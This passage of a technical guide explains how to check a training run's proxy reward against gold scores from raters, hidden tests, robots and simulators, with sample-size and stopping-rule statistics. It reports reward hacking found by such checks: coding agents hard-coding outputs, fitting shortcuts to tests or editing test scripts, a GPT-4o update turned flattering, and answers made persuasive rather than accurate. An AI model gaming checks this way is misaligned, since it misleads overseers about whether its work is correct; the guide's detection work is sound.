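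The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people, and the size of the effect is probably inflated. They are better evidence about the raters, who were hurried and didn't notice when a model had become persuasive without becoming more accurate. A developer who uses human ratings as ground truth should give raters the source material and enough time to use it, even if that means buying fewer ratings.

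### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The flattering version of GPT-4o shows what can happen when the gold score comes from the same source as the proxy. In a small trial before its release, OpenAI looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training reward, along with their preferences between paired answers and how much they used the model. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

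The check that came closest to finding the problem was qualitative. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them had doubts about this version, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable user data over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release on such judgements even when user tests look good.

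Expert impressions are still not a reliable gold score. They are slow to collect and hard to compare between checkpoints, and OpenAI's account covers one case in which the testers turned out to be right. But a developer who wants testers' doubts to count should decide before the run what happens if a tester objects while the metrics look fine.

### Hidden tests for code

For programs, the developer can keep some tests hidden from the model and run them only during checks. This is fast and inexpensive. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) stops each test after six seconds and has at most ten hidden tests per problem, so checking one solution takes at most a minute. A test also gives nearly the same result each time, so most of the noise comes from the choice of problems.

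EvilGenie is a benchmark that makes cheating easy. Its agents, models that can run commands and edit files, work on 154 hard programming problems in a folder that contains most of the tests and the script that runs them. An agent can write the expected outputs into its program or rewrite the script. To detect cheating, Gabor and colleagues ran each solution on a random held-out 30% of the tests, checked for edits to the test files, and had language models read each solution and judge whether it cheated. They then reviewed the flagged solutions themselves.

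On 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code, running a 2025 model, produced 64 solutions that passed every test, visible and hidden. Three of them used shortcuts that fit the tests but didn't solve the general problem. Another six solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of these six, one had expected outputs written into it, three used shortcuts, and two were honest attempts that ran too slowly. The hidden tests therefore missed some bad solutions and flagged some honest ones.

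The hidden tests miss some shortcuts because Gabor and colleagues drew them at random from the same collection as the visible tests. Any kind of input missing from the collection is missing from both sets, so a model that learns a shortcut to pass the visible tests will often pass the hidden ones too. Tests by different writers, or tests that a program generates from the problem's specification, would share fewer gaps with the visible tests.

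Language models did better as detectors. On the clear problems, GPT-5 flagged one honest solution and missed no cheating that the reviewers knew of. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers did not read every solution that the detectors had passed. The models had more trouble with ambiguous problems, where the tests accept only one of several valid answers, and Gabor and colleagues expect larger software projects to be harder too. They cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which a model judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest solutions and missed 16.7% of the cheating. METR found cheating in 2.3% of attempts. At those rates, only about 30% of flagged attempts would be actual cheating. This is less of a problem for a check during training, provided that the judge's error rates stay stable, because a rise in cheating from 2.3% to 20% would lift the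 flagged share from about 6% to 20%, which would be hard to miss.

Hidden tests also reveal little about how a solution was produced. In one EvilGenie run, Google's Gemini edited the test script but submitted a correct program. A gold score based on hidden tests counts that run as a success, although the behaviour could spread later. Running the inexpensive hidden tests on every sampled program and a model judge on a portion of them checks whether all the programs are correct and how some of them were produced.

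### Real hardware

On a robot, the trial is the ground truth, which removes many of the problems with judges. But trials take operator time and cause wear, and most published checks use few of them. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is an older but unusually complete example of such checks. Before working on the cube, the researchers trained controllers in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 target positions in a row, dropped the block or run out of time, and the score was the number of targets reached. Because robot trials were expensive, the researchers tested only seven controllers, with 10 trials each.

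Three of the seven controllers were snapshots from one training run that used *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the controller improves. For comparison, another controller trained for the same time on a fixed range set by hand. The scores are averages with standard errors.

| Controller | Days of training | Score in simulation (500 trials) | Score on the robot (10 trials) |
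|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, widening range | 0.64 | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Snapshot, widening range | 4.37 | 34.4 ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Snapshot, widening range | 13.76 | 40.5 ± 0.7 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Fixed range | 13.78 | 42.5 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |

Ten trials were too few to tell the two early snapshots apart, since their scores differ by 1.8 with a standard error of 1.5, but they were enough to show that the last snapshot was better. They also showed that the controller from the fixed range, which scored highest of the four in simulation, failed on the robot.

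The same study shows that hardware can drift. The researchers retested a controller from their earlier work on the robot, and it scored 4.0, compared with 18.8 originally. They attribute the drop to changes in the robot and the simulator since then. A developer who compares a new controller's score with last month's score for the reference checkpoint may therefore mistake wear on the robot for divergence. Testing both controllers in the same session avoids this error but doubles the number of trials.

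*SOLE-R1* (2026) also uses small numbers of trials. It trains robots on a reward that a model computes from video of them, and periodically measures the current controller's real success rate, typically with 20 trials in simulation or 10 on a real robot. The controller doesn't train directly on these results. But a trial counts as a success if the robot meets the goal at any moment, so a controller that closes a drawer and then knocks it open again would pass. With 10 pass-or-fail trials, the standard error of the success rate can reach 16 percentage points.

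A few trials are enough to detect a large failure. *R2S-EGO* (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot in two virtual scenes, five per scene, and gave each controller 25 simulated trials and 8 real ones with chairs of various types. Controllers from one scene succeeded in 87% of simulated trials and 10% of real ones, compared with 98% and 83% for those from the other, so the gap between the groups was much larger on the robot. Because these were separate finished controllers rather than successive versions of one, the experiment shows that small hardware checks can find a large gap, but not how early in a run they would find it.

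### High-fidelity simulators

A slower, more accurate simulator is an intermediate check between the training simulator and the robot. It needs only computing time, so the developer can run hundreds of trials, as OpenAI's researchers did, until the noise is negligible. The results are still biased, usually toward optimism. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared simulated and real trials of several robot controllers and found that every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of trials, the controller succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the reverse happened in 10. One controller put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials and 3 of 9 real ones. Much of the trouble on such tasks came from the real bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away.

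The researchers conclude that simulated success is an upper bound but that comparisons between controllers carry over. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) supports using simulation to compare checkpoints. Its simulator, built from recordings of real scenes, gave success rates that correlated with those on the real robot at 0.897 or higher. That is encouraging for choosing between a poor checkpoint and a good one, but less so for choosing between two good checkpoints a few points apart. A bias that differs between controllers by as much as 22 points, as in *SO-101 Bench*, could reverse their order.

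A simulator can serve as ground truth only if the controller has not trained in it. OpenAI's simulated test used the range of conditions that the researchers had set by hand. The controller from the fixed range had trained on those same conditions, so its high test score was simply its proxy score. The snapshots from the widening range had never trained on that particular set, and their simulated scores rose in the same order as their scores on the robot. A gold simulator should therefore have different physics code, different settings or both, and the developer should not tune the training simulator to match it.

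### Could the model raise this score without getting better?

A useful test of any gold score, before the run begins, is whether a model could raise it without getting better at the intended task. If it could, and the proxy rewards the same behaviour, the gold score will rise along with the proxy and the check will miss the divergence between the proxy and the intended task.

| Gold score | Cost of one sample | Main source of noise | How the score could rise without better quality |
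|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | One pass of a model | Choice of prompts | The model finds an error that the proxy and gold reward model share |
| Human raters | $1 to $9 and 3 to 10 minutes for Wen and colleagues | Disagreement between raters | Wrong answers become more persuasive |
| Hidden tests | Up to a minute for Gabor and colleagues | Choice of problems | Shortcuts fit gaps in the whole test collection |
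| Real hardware | Operator time and wear | Few trials | Behaviour meets the success condition without completing the task |
| High-fidelity simulator | Computing | Little, with hundreds of trials | The controller exploits an error common to both simulators |

To check whether the gold score shares the proxy's flaws, a developer can list the people, data, tests and software behind each and look for overlaps. For GPT-4o, users' thumbs-up ratings would have appeared under both. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests, almost exactly as the training reward did. Adding a model judge doesn't help if it favors the same features as the proxy, which may be why a general chat benchmark barely registered the hacking in Wang and colleagues' runs.

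A more direct method is to show the raters answers with a deliberate fault. In the example run, the developer could instruct the starting model to praise its own answers, collect 100 such answers and 100 ordinary ones, and have the raters score all 200 without knowing which are which. This costs $1,000. The random error in the difference is about 0.14 units, so a drop of 1 unit would be unmistakable. If the raters score the self-praising answers at least as highly as the ordinary ones, more ratings during training won't help, and the developer needs better instructions for the raters or a separate test for self-praise. This method can test only for exploits the developer has thought of.

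For the others, the developer can audit the gold score itself. At a few checkpoints, experts without a time limit examine some of the outputs that ordinary raters have already judged, much as Wen and colleagues compared raters' verdicts with known answers. The developer then tracks how often raters approve outputs that the experts reject. In the example run, 30 reviews at a hypothetical $50 each would cost $1,500, as much as three training steps. Thirty reviews are too few to detect a small shift, but if most of the 30 outputs were wrong answers, a jump from 41% to 65% in the approval of wrong answers would usually be visible. If the rate rises, the developer should stop relying on the ordinary ratings, even if those ratings are still going up.

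## Deciding how many samples one check needs

A check compares two averages, each from a limited number of ratings, so they will differ somewhat even if the checkpoints are equally good. The number of ratings the developer needs depends mainly on how small a drop the check has to detect.

### The formula

The standard deviation of a single rating, σ, is 1 unit in the example run. If the developer buys *n* ratings for each checkpoint, the difference between the two averages has a *standard error* (typical random error) of σ√(2/n). The developer raises an alarm when the new average is more than z_a standard errors below the reference average. The value of z_a determines the false-alarm rate *a*, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. For a 5% rate and normally distributed errors, z_a = 1.645.

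Now suppose that the true gold score has fallen by Δ. The measured fall varies around Δ, so if Δ sits exactly at the threshold, the check misses the fall half the time. For a power of 90%, Δ has to lie a further z_b = 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold, where *b* is the remaining 10% chance of a miss. Therefore

Δ = (z_a + z_b) σ √(2/n)

and solving for *n* gives the number of ratings for each checkpoint:

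n = 2(z_a + z_b)² σ² / Δ²

With the example run's numbers, this is about 17.1/Δ². The table applies this formula to three drops from the best gain, which is 1 unit. It lists each drop at the step where a slow decline along the x(1 − ln x) curve would reach it.

| Fall to detect | Step | Ratings per checkpoint | Cost of rating both checkpoints | Worth of the lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 600 | 48,500 | $485,000 | $19,000 |
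| 10.8% | 750 | 1,460 | $14,600 | $108,000 |
| 38.6% | 1,000 | 115 | $1,150 | $386,000 |

The 5% rate applies to one check, so a run with many checks needs a stricter threshold at each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of the formula for comparing any two language models. That version is two-sided, meaning it tests for a difference in either direction, which raises z_a to 1.96 and the number of ratings by 23%. A developer who only wants to know whether to stop can use the one-sided version.

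### Why a check cannot find the exact peak

Detecting the fall at step 600 would cost nearly as much as the entire training run and would avoid a loss of $19,000. The cost rises steeply because a small fall is proportional to the square of the overshoot, and the number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall. Halving the overshoot that a check can detect therefore takes about sixteen times as many ratings.

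Testing for a plateau is expensive too. In the example run, a hundred steps are worth their cost if they add at least 0.05 units. Detecting a difference of that size between two checkpoints takes about 6,850 ratings per checkpoint, or $68,500 in total, which is more than the $50,000 it costs to run the steps.

The developer can also use the formula to find the smallest fall detectable with a given number of ratings. With 100 ratings per checkpoint, the smallest fall the check can detect with 90% power is 0.41 units, which the slow decline would not reach before the planned end of the run. With 400 ratings, it is 0.21 units, which the decline would reach around step 855. Detecting a sudden exploit that cuts the score by 0.4 units within a hundred steps takes only about 107 ratings per checkpoint.

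These figures include new ratings of the reference checkpoint at every check. A developer can instead rate the reference once, with many more ratings than any later checkpoint gets. This removes most of the reference's share of the error, so each later check needs only about half as many ratings as the formula gives. But any error left in the reference average carries over to every comparison, and the raters may have become stricter or more lenient since they rated it. Having them rate some of the reference's old outputs again in each new batch would reveal such a change.

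### Using the same prompts for both checkpoints

Some prompts are harder than others. If each checkpoint answers a different random set, one of them may get the easier set, and the comparison will favour it. If both answer the same prompts, the developer can subtract the two scores prompt by prompt, and the difficulty of the prompt largely cancels. Let ρ be the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt. The formula becomes

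n = 2(1 − ρ)(z_a + z_b)² σ² / Δ²

At ρ = 0.3, detecting the fall of 10.8% takes about 1,020 ratings per checkpoint instead of 1,460. At ρ = 0.5, it takes about 730. Two checkpoints of one model probably do badly on the same prompts more often than two unrelated models would, although noise in the ratings lowers ρ. If the same person rates both answers, in random order and without knowing which is which, that person's general strictness also cancels out.

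*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it adds power without requiring more samples. Miller's article also recommends it, but one of its worked examples understates the gain. For two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, the article reports that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. By its own formula, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power therefore takes about 727 questions instead of the 969 given in the example.

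The opposite mistake, taking too few samples, is more serious. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut of multiplying the sample size from a standard calculator by (1 − ρ). Some calculators base that size on the variance of one model's score and omit the factor of 2 for comparing two models. In the paper's example, the shortcut gives half of the roughly 1,028 prompts needed. Halving the sample this way reduces a planned power of 90% to about 66%.

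Pairing also requires a standard error that accounts for related questions. Ten questions about the same document provide fewer than ten independent samples, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. Miller found that for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the example run's σ were underestimated by that much, the checks would need roughly three to six times as many ratings as planned.

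### More prompts or more raters?

For an average score, one rating per output is always the best use of a fixed number of ratings, as long as new outputs cost almost nothing. With 300 ratings, for example, a developer could have one person rate each of 300 outputs or three people rate each of 100. Suppose 37% of the variance in a rating comes from the rater, as in the programming task that Wen and colleagues gave their raters, and 63% comes from the prompt and the answer. Using three raters per output reduces only the rater's part, so the variance of the average is (0.63 + 0.37/3)/100, the same as from about 133 outputs with one rating each.

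*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with actual ratings. Studies with one rating on each of *n* documents ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on each of *n*/2.

Two studies that seem to contradict this measured how closely a model's output matches human judgement of each item, so they needed an accurate human reference for every item. A check during training needs only an average over items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare two models against human judgements and found that, for two of its three measures, more ratings per item were better than more items. For one of those two, mean absolute error, a significant result required at least 25 raters even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through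 Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits.

In the second of these studies, giving separate groups of raters separate batches of items added variance and raised the necessary budget. If five raters score all of a new checkpoint's outputs and five others score the reference's, leniency in the first group could hide a drop in quality. Each rater should see outputs from both checkpoints, and it is better to have many raters score a few outputs each than to have a few raters score many.

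For the same number of ratings, new prompts make a check more precise than extra answers to the same prompts do. In an example by Miller, where answers are right or wrong and the prompts' difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every prompt reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of prompts halves it. No number of extra answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Extra answers make sense mainly when suitable prompts are scarce.

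### Rating more where scores vary more

Ratings of easy prompts may vary little, so a few are enough to estimate their average. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If both halves have the same average, the standard deviation over all prompts is 1, as in the example run. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of ratings is proportional to its share of prompts times its standard deviation, which puts seven of every eight ratings on the hard prompts. The developer averages each group separately and weights the two averages equally. For the same number of ratings, this reduces the variance of the overall average by 36%, so detecting the 10.8% fall takes about 940 ratings per checkpoint instead of 1,460.

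The developer needs at least rough estimates of the standard deviations. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, estimate them while collecting scores. Their method divides a budget among judge models with different prices and prompts with different amounts of noise. It beat an even split on simulated data and on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. The method aims to score each answer accurately, but a check needs only the average score.

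During training, an exploit may first appear on prompts that used to be easy, where an allocation based on earlier checkpoints puts almost no ratings. In the example, a developer might reserve a quarter of the ratings for the easy half and accept some loss of precision. Re-estimating the standard deviations at every check would also help.

### Robots that succeed or fail

When each trial is a success or a failure, the variance depends only on the success rate *p* and equals p(1 − p). The number of trials per controller for detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ is

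n = (z_a + z_b)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 86 trials with each controller. Twenty trials with each would detect that fall only about 40% of the time. At 90% power, 20 trials can detect a fall from 80% to about 39%, and 100 trials can detect a fall to about 61%. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for 20 trials.

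An interval around each success rate shows the same thing. The usual calculation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, breaks down near 0% and 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, for example, it gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tested a system that writes training setups for robots, lists the intervals for 10 trials. The intervals for 20 and 100 trials follow from the formula.

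| Trials | 95% interval after 80% successes | 95% interval after 60% successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 31–83% |
| 20 | 58–92% | 39–78% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 50–69% |

The two intervals overlap widely with 20 trials but not at all with 100. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, a controller that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, calculated by a slightly different method. The survey also reports that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per controller, even with a power of only 80%. It adds that trials with the same setup or operator may be correlated, in which case a given number of trials gives the developer less information.

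A developer who cannot run 86 trials may still act on weaker evidence. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one controller succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at making pancakes and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the first controller is truly better is about 90%. That is too weak to publish as proof, but it may be enough to justify going back to a saved checkpoint.

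Pairing also helps with robots. The developer can start both controllers from the same positions, with the same objects, and count only the cases in which one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose only the reference succeeds in 25% of cases and only the new controller succeeds in 5%. Their success rates could again be 80% and 60%, but detecting the difference takes about 56 cases instead of 86. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this design to compare controllers for teams of robots. A new controller passes only if the evidence supports the claim that it is at most five percentage points worse than the reference. A developer who applied this rule with 20 trials per check would stop almost every training run.

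Partial credit gives more information per trial. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a trial scored 0 if the robot never grasped the object, 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for the complete task, with other scores in between. Among scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, pass-or-fail scores vary the most. But a fall in the average could mean clumsier grasping or fewer completed tasks, so the developer should decide beforehand what credit each stage deserves.

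### Combining many cheap scores with a few gold ones

*Prediction-powered inference* can reduce the number of gold ratings needed by using cheap scores, without assuming those scores are accurate. The scores can come from the proxy itself or from a separate judge model. The procedure for one checkpoint has four steps.

1. Have the checkpoint write many outputs, say 10,000, and score them all cheaply. Suppose that the average is 1.40.
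2. Pick 200 of them at random and have people rate those.
3. Average the difference, gold rating minus cheap score, over the 200. If the gold average is 0.95 and the cheap average of the same 200 outputs is 1.35, the difference is −0.40.
4. Add this correction to the cheap average of all 10,000, which gives an estimate of 1.00.

The 200 ratings alone would have given 0.95. The cheap scores show that these 200 outputs were a little worse than the rest, by 0.05 on the cheap scale, and the estimate allows for this. With *c* for the cheap score of an output and *g* for its gold rating,

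estimate = average of c over all outputs + average of (g − c) over the outputs with both

A cheap rater who is too generous raises the mean cheap score and lowers the mean gold-minus-cheap difference by the same amount on average, so the estimate stays unbiased. When cheap scores are plentiful, its variance is Var(g − c)/n instead of Var(g)/n, where g is the gold rating, c is the cheap score and n is the number of gold-rated samples. The method therefore helps when g − c varies less than g.

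Cheap scores still cost something, and too few gold ratings make the correction noisy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best split. They score each of *T* outputs cheaply and send each one to the gold rater with probability *p*. To keep the average unbiased, they divide each gold correction by *p*, because every output that goes to the gold rater stands for 1/p outputs. The variance of the estimate is then

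(1/T) [ V + D(1/p − 1) ]

where V is the variance of the gold ratings and D the average of (g − c)². The cost is T(k_g p + k_c), where k_g and k_c are the prices of a gold rating and a cheap one. The lowest variance for a given budget comes from

p = √( (k_c / k_g) · D / (V − D) )

If D is close to V or above it, the cheap scores predict the gold ratings little or no better than a constant guess would, and the best policy is to buy a gold rating for every sample.

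If a judge model in the example run costs 5 cents per output and D is 0.4, *p* is about 8%. Detecting the 10.8% fall then takes roughly 8,000 judge scores and 660 human ratings per checkpoint, which cost about $3,700 instead of $7,300.

D includes the square of the average gap between the proxy and gold scores. A proxy that overrates every output by 1 unit ranks the outputs perfectly but has D = 1, so using the formula would mean discarding it. Subtracting the average gap first avoids this. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate the proxy's scores before using them.

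They also derive a policy that sends each output for gold rating with a probability proportional to the cheap rater's expected error on it, capped at 1, and divides each correction by that output's probability. Their main test estimated how often people's comparisons on Chatbot Arena would favour GPT-4 over Claude 2.1, with ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash serving as the gold rating and a small model, Gemma-3 4B, as the cheap rater. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget that gold ratings alone would need. On a subset with only the easiest and hardest cases it needed about 50%, but its advantage over sending outputs at random was much larger.

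The settings for this test came from comparisons of other models. When Angelopoulos and colleagues instead estimated them from gold ratings of the first 200 outputs, the gains were smaller but still consistent. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing which outputs to send for gold ratings was hardly better than sending them at random, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little. In the example run, estimating the settings from 200 gold ratings would cost $1,000 per check. The developer could instead reuse the settings from the previous check, since wrong settings make the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as every output has some chance of a gold rating.

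*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* proposes a similar scheme in which several cheap raters score each output and experts check those the raters disagree on. This would miss an exploit that fools all the cheap raters, so experts should also check some outputs the raters agree on.

### What the saving depends on

The size of the saving comes down to the correlation *r* between cheap and gold scores on the same outputs. One can improve the estimate by multiplying the cheap scores by a weight, which shrinks towards zero as they become less informative. With the best weight and unlimited cheap scores, the variance is (1 − r²)V/n. The cheap scores then have the same effect as multiplying the number of gold ratings by

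1 / (1 − r²)

The factor 1/(1 − r²) is 1.3 at r = 0.5, 2 at r = 0.71 and 5.3 at r = 0.9. Noise in human ratings limits this factor, because no proxy score can predict that noise. If raters disagree as much as they did on Wen and colleagues' programs, r² against a single rating cannot exceed 0.63, so the factor cannot exceed 2.7.

Divergence between the cheap and gold scores lowers *r* just when the developer needs the check. Suppose the two scores start with a correlation of 0.7 and a variance of 1 each. An exploit then spreads to 40% of outputs, adding 1 unit to their cheap scores and subtracting 1 unit from their gold scores. The correlation falls to 0.37, and the factor falls from 1.96 to 1.16. A developer who planned for half as many ratings based on the earlier correlation now has a much noisier check than expected. The estimate is still unbiased if the gold ratings come from the current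 checkpoint. Reusing the correction from an earlier checkpoint would be a serious mistake, because divergence changes the correction. The developer should also recalculate the standard error at each check from that check's ratings.

The benefit of judge scores is also limited when the model is at least as good as its judge. For scores that are either right or wrong, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true score at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. However many judge scores the developer collects, they can then at most double the effective number of gold ratings. No other unbiased method does better if it treats the two scores as black boxes. If the same bound held for the graded scores in the example run, the ratings per checkpoint for the 10.8% fall would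 drop from 1,460 to no fewer than 730.

Agreement is also a poor guide to the saving. If a model is right 80% of the time, two judges can each agree with the true score 80% of the time and give different savings. A judge that accepts 75% of right answers and rejects every wrong one gives a saving factor of 1.6, while one that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives 1.12. A judge that accepts everything also agrees 80% of the time but gives no saving.

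Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for existing models on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also stayed below 2 on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor, but not above 2 for models about as good as the judge. They note that the main ways around the bound are to use tasks where judging is much easier than answering or judges with plenty of specialised training data.

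This helps explain how Angelopoulos and colleagues could need only 40% of the budget, a 2.5-fold reduction. Their cheap rater had trained on the gold rater's verdicts, and both were language models. Their policy also chose which outputs to send, which the bound does not cover. Human raters are harder to predict, so a developer with human gold ratings should plan for a smaller saving.

Pairing and cheap scores both reduce the number of gold samples needed, partly by removing the same variation in prompt difficulty, so their savings do not multiply. For a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the cheap and gold score differences for two checkpoints on the same prompt. This correlation is probably lower than *r*, since a cheap rater may find it easier to recognise a hard prompt than to tell two similar answers apart.

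### The correction measures the gap

When the cheap score is the proxy, the average of (g − c) is the proxy-gold gap with its sign reversed. The developer gets an estimate of the gap from the same ratings, at no extra cost. The change in the gold score since the reference checkpoint is

G(t) − G(r) = [P(t) − P(r)] − [E(t) − E(r)]

where t and r are now the training steps of the two checkpoints. With thousands of proxy scores, the first bracket is almost exact, so nearly all of the uncertainty lies in the growth of the gap. In the four-step example the gap is 0.40 units. If it grows to 0.90 at the next check while the proxy average rises from 1.40 to 1.70, the gold score has fallen by 0.20.

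Harmless noise can also widen the gap, so the developer should still judge by the gold score. However, the outputs with the largest differences are a good place to look for an exploit. If the cheap rater is a separate judge, the correction measures that judge's error and gives no direct information about the proxy.

### Simulators and real robots

The same arithmetic works for robots, where statisticians know it as the method of *control variates*. Let X be the result of a real trial and Y the result of a simulated trial from the same starting position. The developer replaces X with

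X − λ(Y − average of Y over many simulated trials)

If the simulated trial went worse than usual, the starting position was probably hard, so the formula raises the real result to compensate. The best weight is λ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y), which leaves a variance of (1 − r²)Var(X), the same as for cheap raters. Setting λ = 1 gives the four-step procedure.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a control variate during training to estimate how much reward a controller will collect from a given state. The paper compares this with mixing real and simulated data, which pulls the estimate towards the simulator's errors. On a simulated humanoid, the control variate gave smaller errors than real data alone at every amount of real data. Mixing was the most accurate with the least data, but the control variate was more accurate than mixing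 beyond about 2,000 real samples. The "real" robot was a simulation with different physical settings, so the size of these gains on hardware is unknown. For a check, mixing would be the worse choice even with few trials, because a controller that exploits the simulator raises its simulated score, which would raise the mixed score too.

On a real robot arm, the savings were modest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* used 60 real trials, each with a matching simulation, and hundreds of further simulations with other objects. The method saved more than 25% of hardware trials for a controller whose real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, more than 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and none at about −0.05. The formula would allow a saving of up to 52% at 0.72. Part of the difference is probably because the method gives simulated scores full weight instead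 of the optimal weight, and because its intervals are valid for any number of trials.

The match between real and simulated results improved when the researchers used the same random seed for both and, for each real starting point, averaged 20 simulations run from slightly different positions around it. Neither change required more time on the robot.

With few real trials, control variates can give an interval that is too narrow, because the remaining variance is usually estimated from the same small sample and that estimate can be too low. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested such intervals using one simulator in place of reality, and found that they could contain the true average less often as the number of simulations grew. If the interval is too narrow, a developer can mistake chance variation for a real decline and stop a healthy run. With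 a few dozen trials or fewer, a developer should use a method with a guarantee for small samples or use the real trials alone.

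## Deciding when a low score should stop the run

If each check uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a healthy run with ten checks has ten chances of a false alarm. The developer therefore needs a rule that limits false alarms across the whole run and still reacts quickly when the gold score really falls.

### Repeating a 5% test

In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated what happens when a researcher repeats a 5% test after each new batch of data and stops at the first significant result. If there is no real difference, the researcher still finds one about 14% of the time with five tests and 19% with ten.

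Those looks overlap, since the tenth includes the data from the first nine. Checks during training overlap less because each one rates a new checkpoint, so repeated checking inflates the false-alarm rate more. If the developer also collects new ratings of the reference checkpoint each time, ten checks of a healthy plateau give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the developer rates the reference only once, with as many ratings as each later checkpoint gets, the comparisons share the reference's error and the chance is about 25%.

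| What each look compares | False alarm within 5 looks | False alarm within 10 looks |
|---|---|---|
| The same two checkpoints, with more ratings each time | 14% | 19% |
| A new checkpoint and a reference rated once | 17% | 25% |
| A new checkpoint and a freshly rated reference | 23% | 40% |

The first row is for a two-sided test, the others for a one-sided test.

Robot researchers face the same temptation when a small comparison is inconclusive and a few more trials might settle it. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to a finished batch and testing again invalidates the original error rate.

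### The best score so far is partly luck

The best-scoring checkpoint so far is a natural baseline for each new one because the developer would go back to it, but its score may be the highest because it is good or because its ratings happened to be generous. Suppose that five checkpoints are equally good and each has 100 ratings, giving each average a standard error of 0.1 units. The highest of the five averages can be expected to overstate the true score by about 0.12 units, and the highest of ten by about 0.15.

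In a 5% test of two such averages, the alarm threshold is a drop of 0.23 units. A sixth checkpoint that is just as good as the first five will score that far below the best of them about 17% of the time. With ten earlier checkpoints, this happens 25% of the time.

The developer can remove this bias by rating the winner again and discarding the ratings that made it the winner. In the example run, 400 fresh ratings cost $2,000 and have a standard error of 0.05 units. This cost recurs only when the reference changes, so it makes sense to replace the reference only when a new checkpoint clearly beats it.

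Sometimes the developer wants to rank several checkpoints, not just compare the newest with one reference. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and splitting a 5% error budget equally among them leaves about 0.1% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this penalty by passing a pair's share to the undecided pairs once the trials settle it. Three controllers, for example, make three pairs, which start with 1.67% each under an equal split. After the first pair is decided, the other two have 2.5% each, and the last has the full 5%.

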